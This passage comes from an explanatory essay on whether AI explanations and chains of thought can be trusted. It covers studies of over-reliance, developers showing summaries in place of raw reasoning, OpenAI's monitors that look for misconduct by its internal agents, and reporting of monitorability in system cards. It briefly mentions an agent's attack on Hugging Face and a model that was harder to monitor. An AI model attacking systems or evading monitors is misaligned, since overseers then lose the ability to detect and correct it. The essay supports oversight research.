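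An explanation that helps in this way does not have to be faithful, because the reader can check it against the question. Herbert cannot do this when a program ranks job applicants, because April's application does not show whether the program used her race. He needs a faithful explanation, and the experiments on exam questions did not test whether people can recognise one.

Links to evidence can help people check facts. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people more cautious. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies examine the sources.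 A link may therefore reassure readers who never open it. Kim and colleagues also expect no benefit from links that are broken or lead to junk.

Older research on automation was more positive. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which operators worked with a software agent that recommended actions. When the display included the agent's reasoning, the rate at which operators correctly rejected its recommendations rose by 12 per cent. Adding information about the agent's uncertainty raised the rate by another 14 per cent. But *Human-AI Teaming* also warns that even explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too much on a system. The operators used a system designed for one job, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

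### Who gets to see the reasoning?

The developer of a commercial model decides how much of the model's reasoning other people can read. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the raw chains of thought. Users of DeepSeek-R1 can read its raw reasoning. OpenAI uses monitors that read the raw text to look for misconduct by the agents it runs internally. Greenblatt's team could investigate the attack on Hugging Face in detail because it had the transcripts, which an ordinary OpenAI customer would not have.

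Under this arrangement, the company whose product is being examined holds the best evidence. Outsiders can ask the same follow-up questions that OpenAI tried, but they mainly see the replies, which were less informative than the reasoning behind them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers somewhat less accurately with a summary than with the raw text, though the difference was small and an older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries. Relying on summaries would probably be a greater handicap for a professional investigator, who needs the details.

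Outsiders therefore depend on what developers publish about their own tests. In April 2026, OpenAI promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. Guan and colleagues added results to the cards of four earlier models and released most of the test data so that other developers could report the same measure. This reporting has already had some value, because outsiders learned from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

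Li and colleagues want developers to state exactly what each test supports. A report would name the record the researchers examined and label each link from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. They give the example of an imagined university that wants to know whether its AI tutor defers to false claims by experts. Based on their own study, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases, but it could not present the tutor's chain of thought to students as a true account of how it reached an answer. Before treating an answer as based on the written reasoning, the university would have to change steps in that reasoning and check whether the answer changed too.
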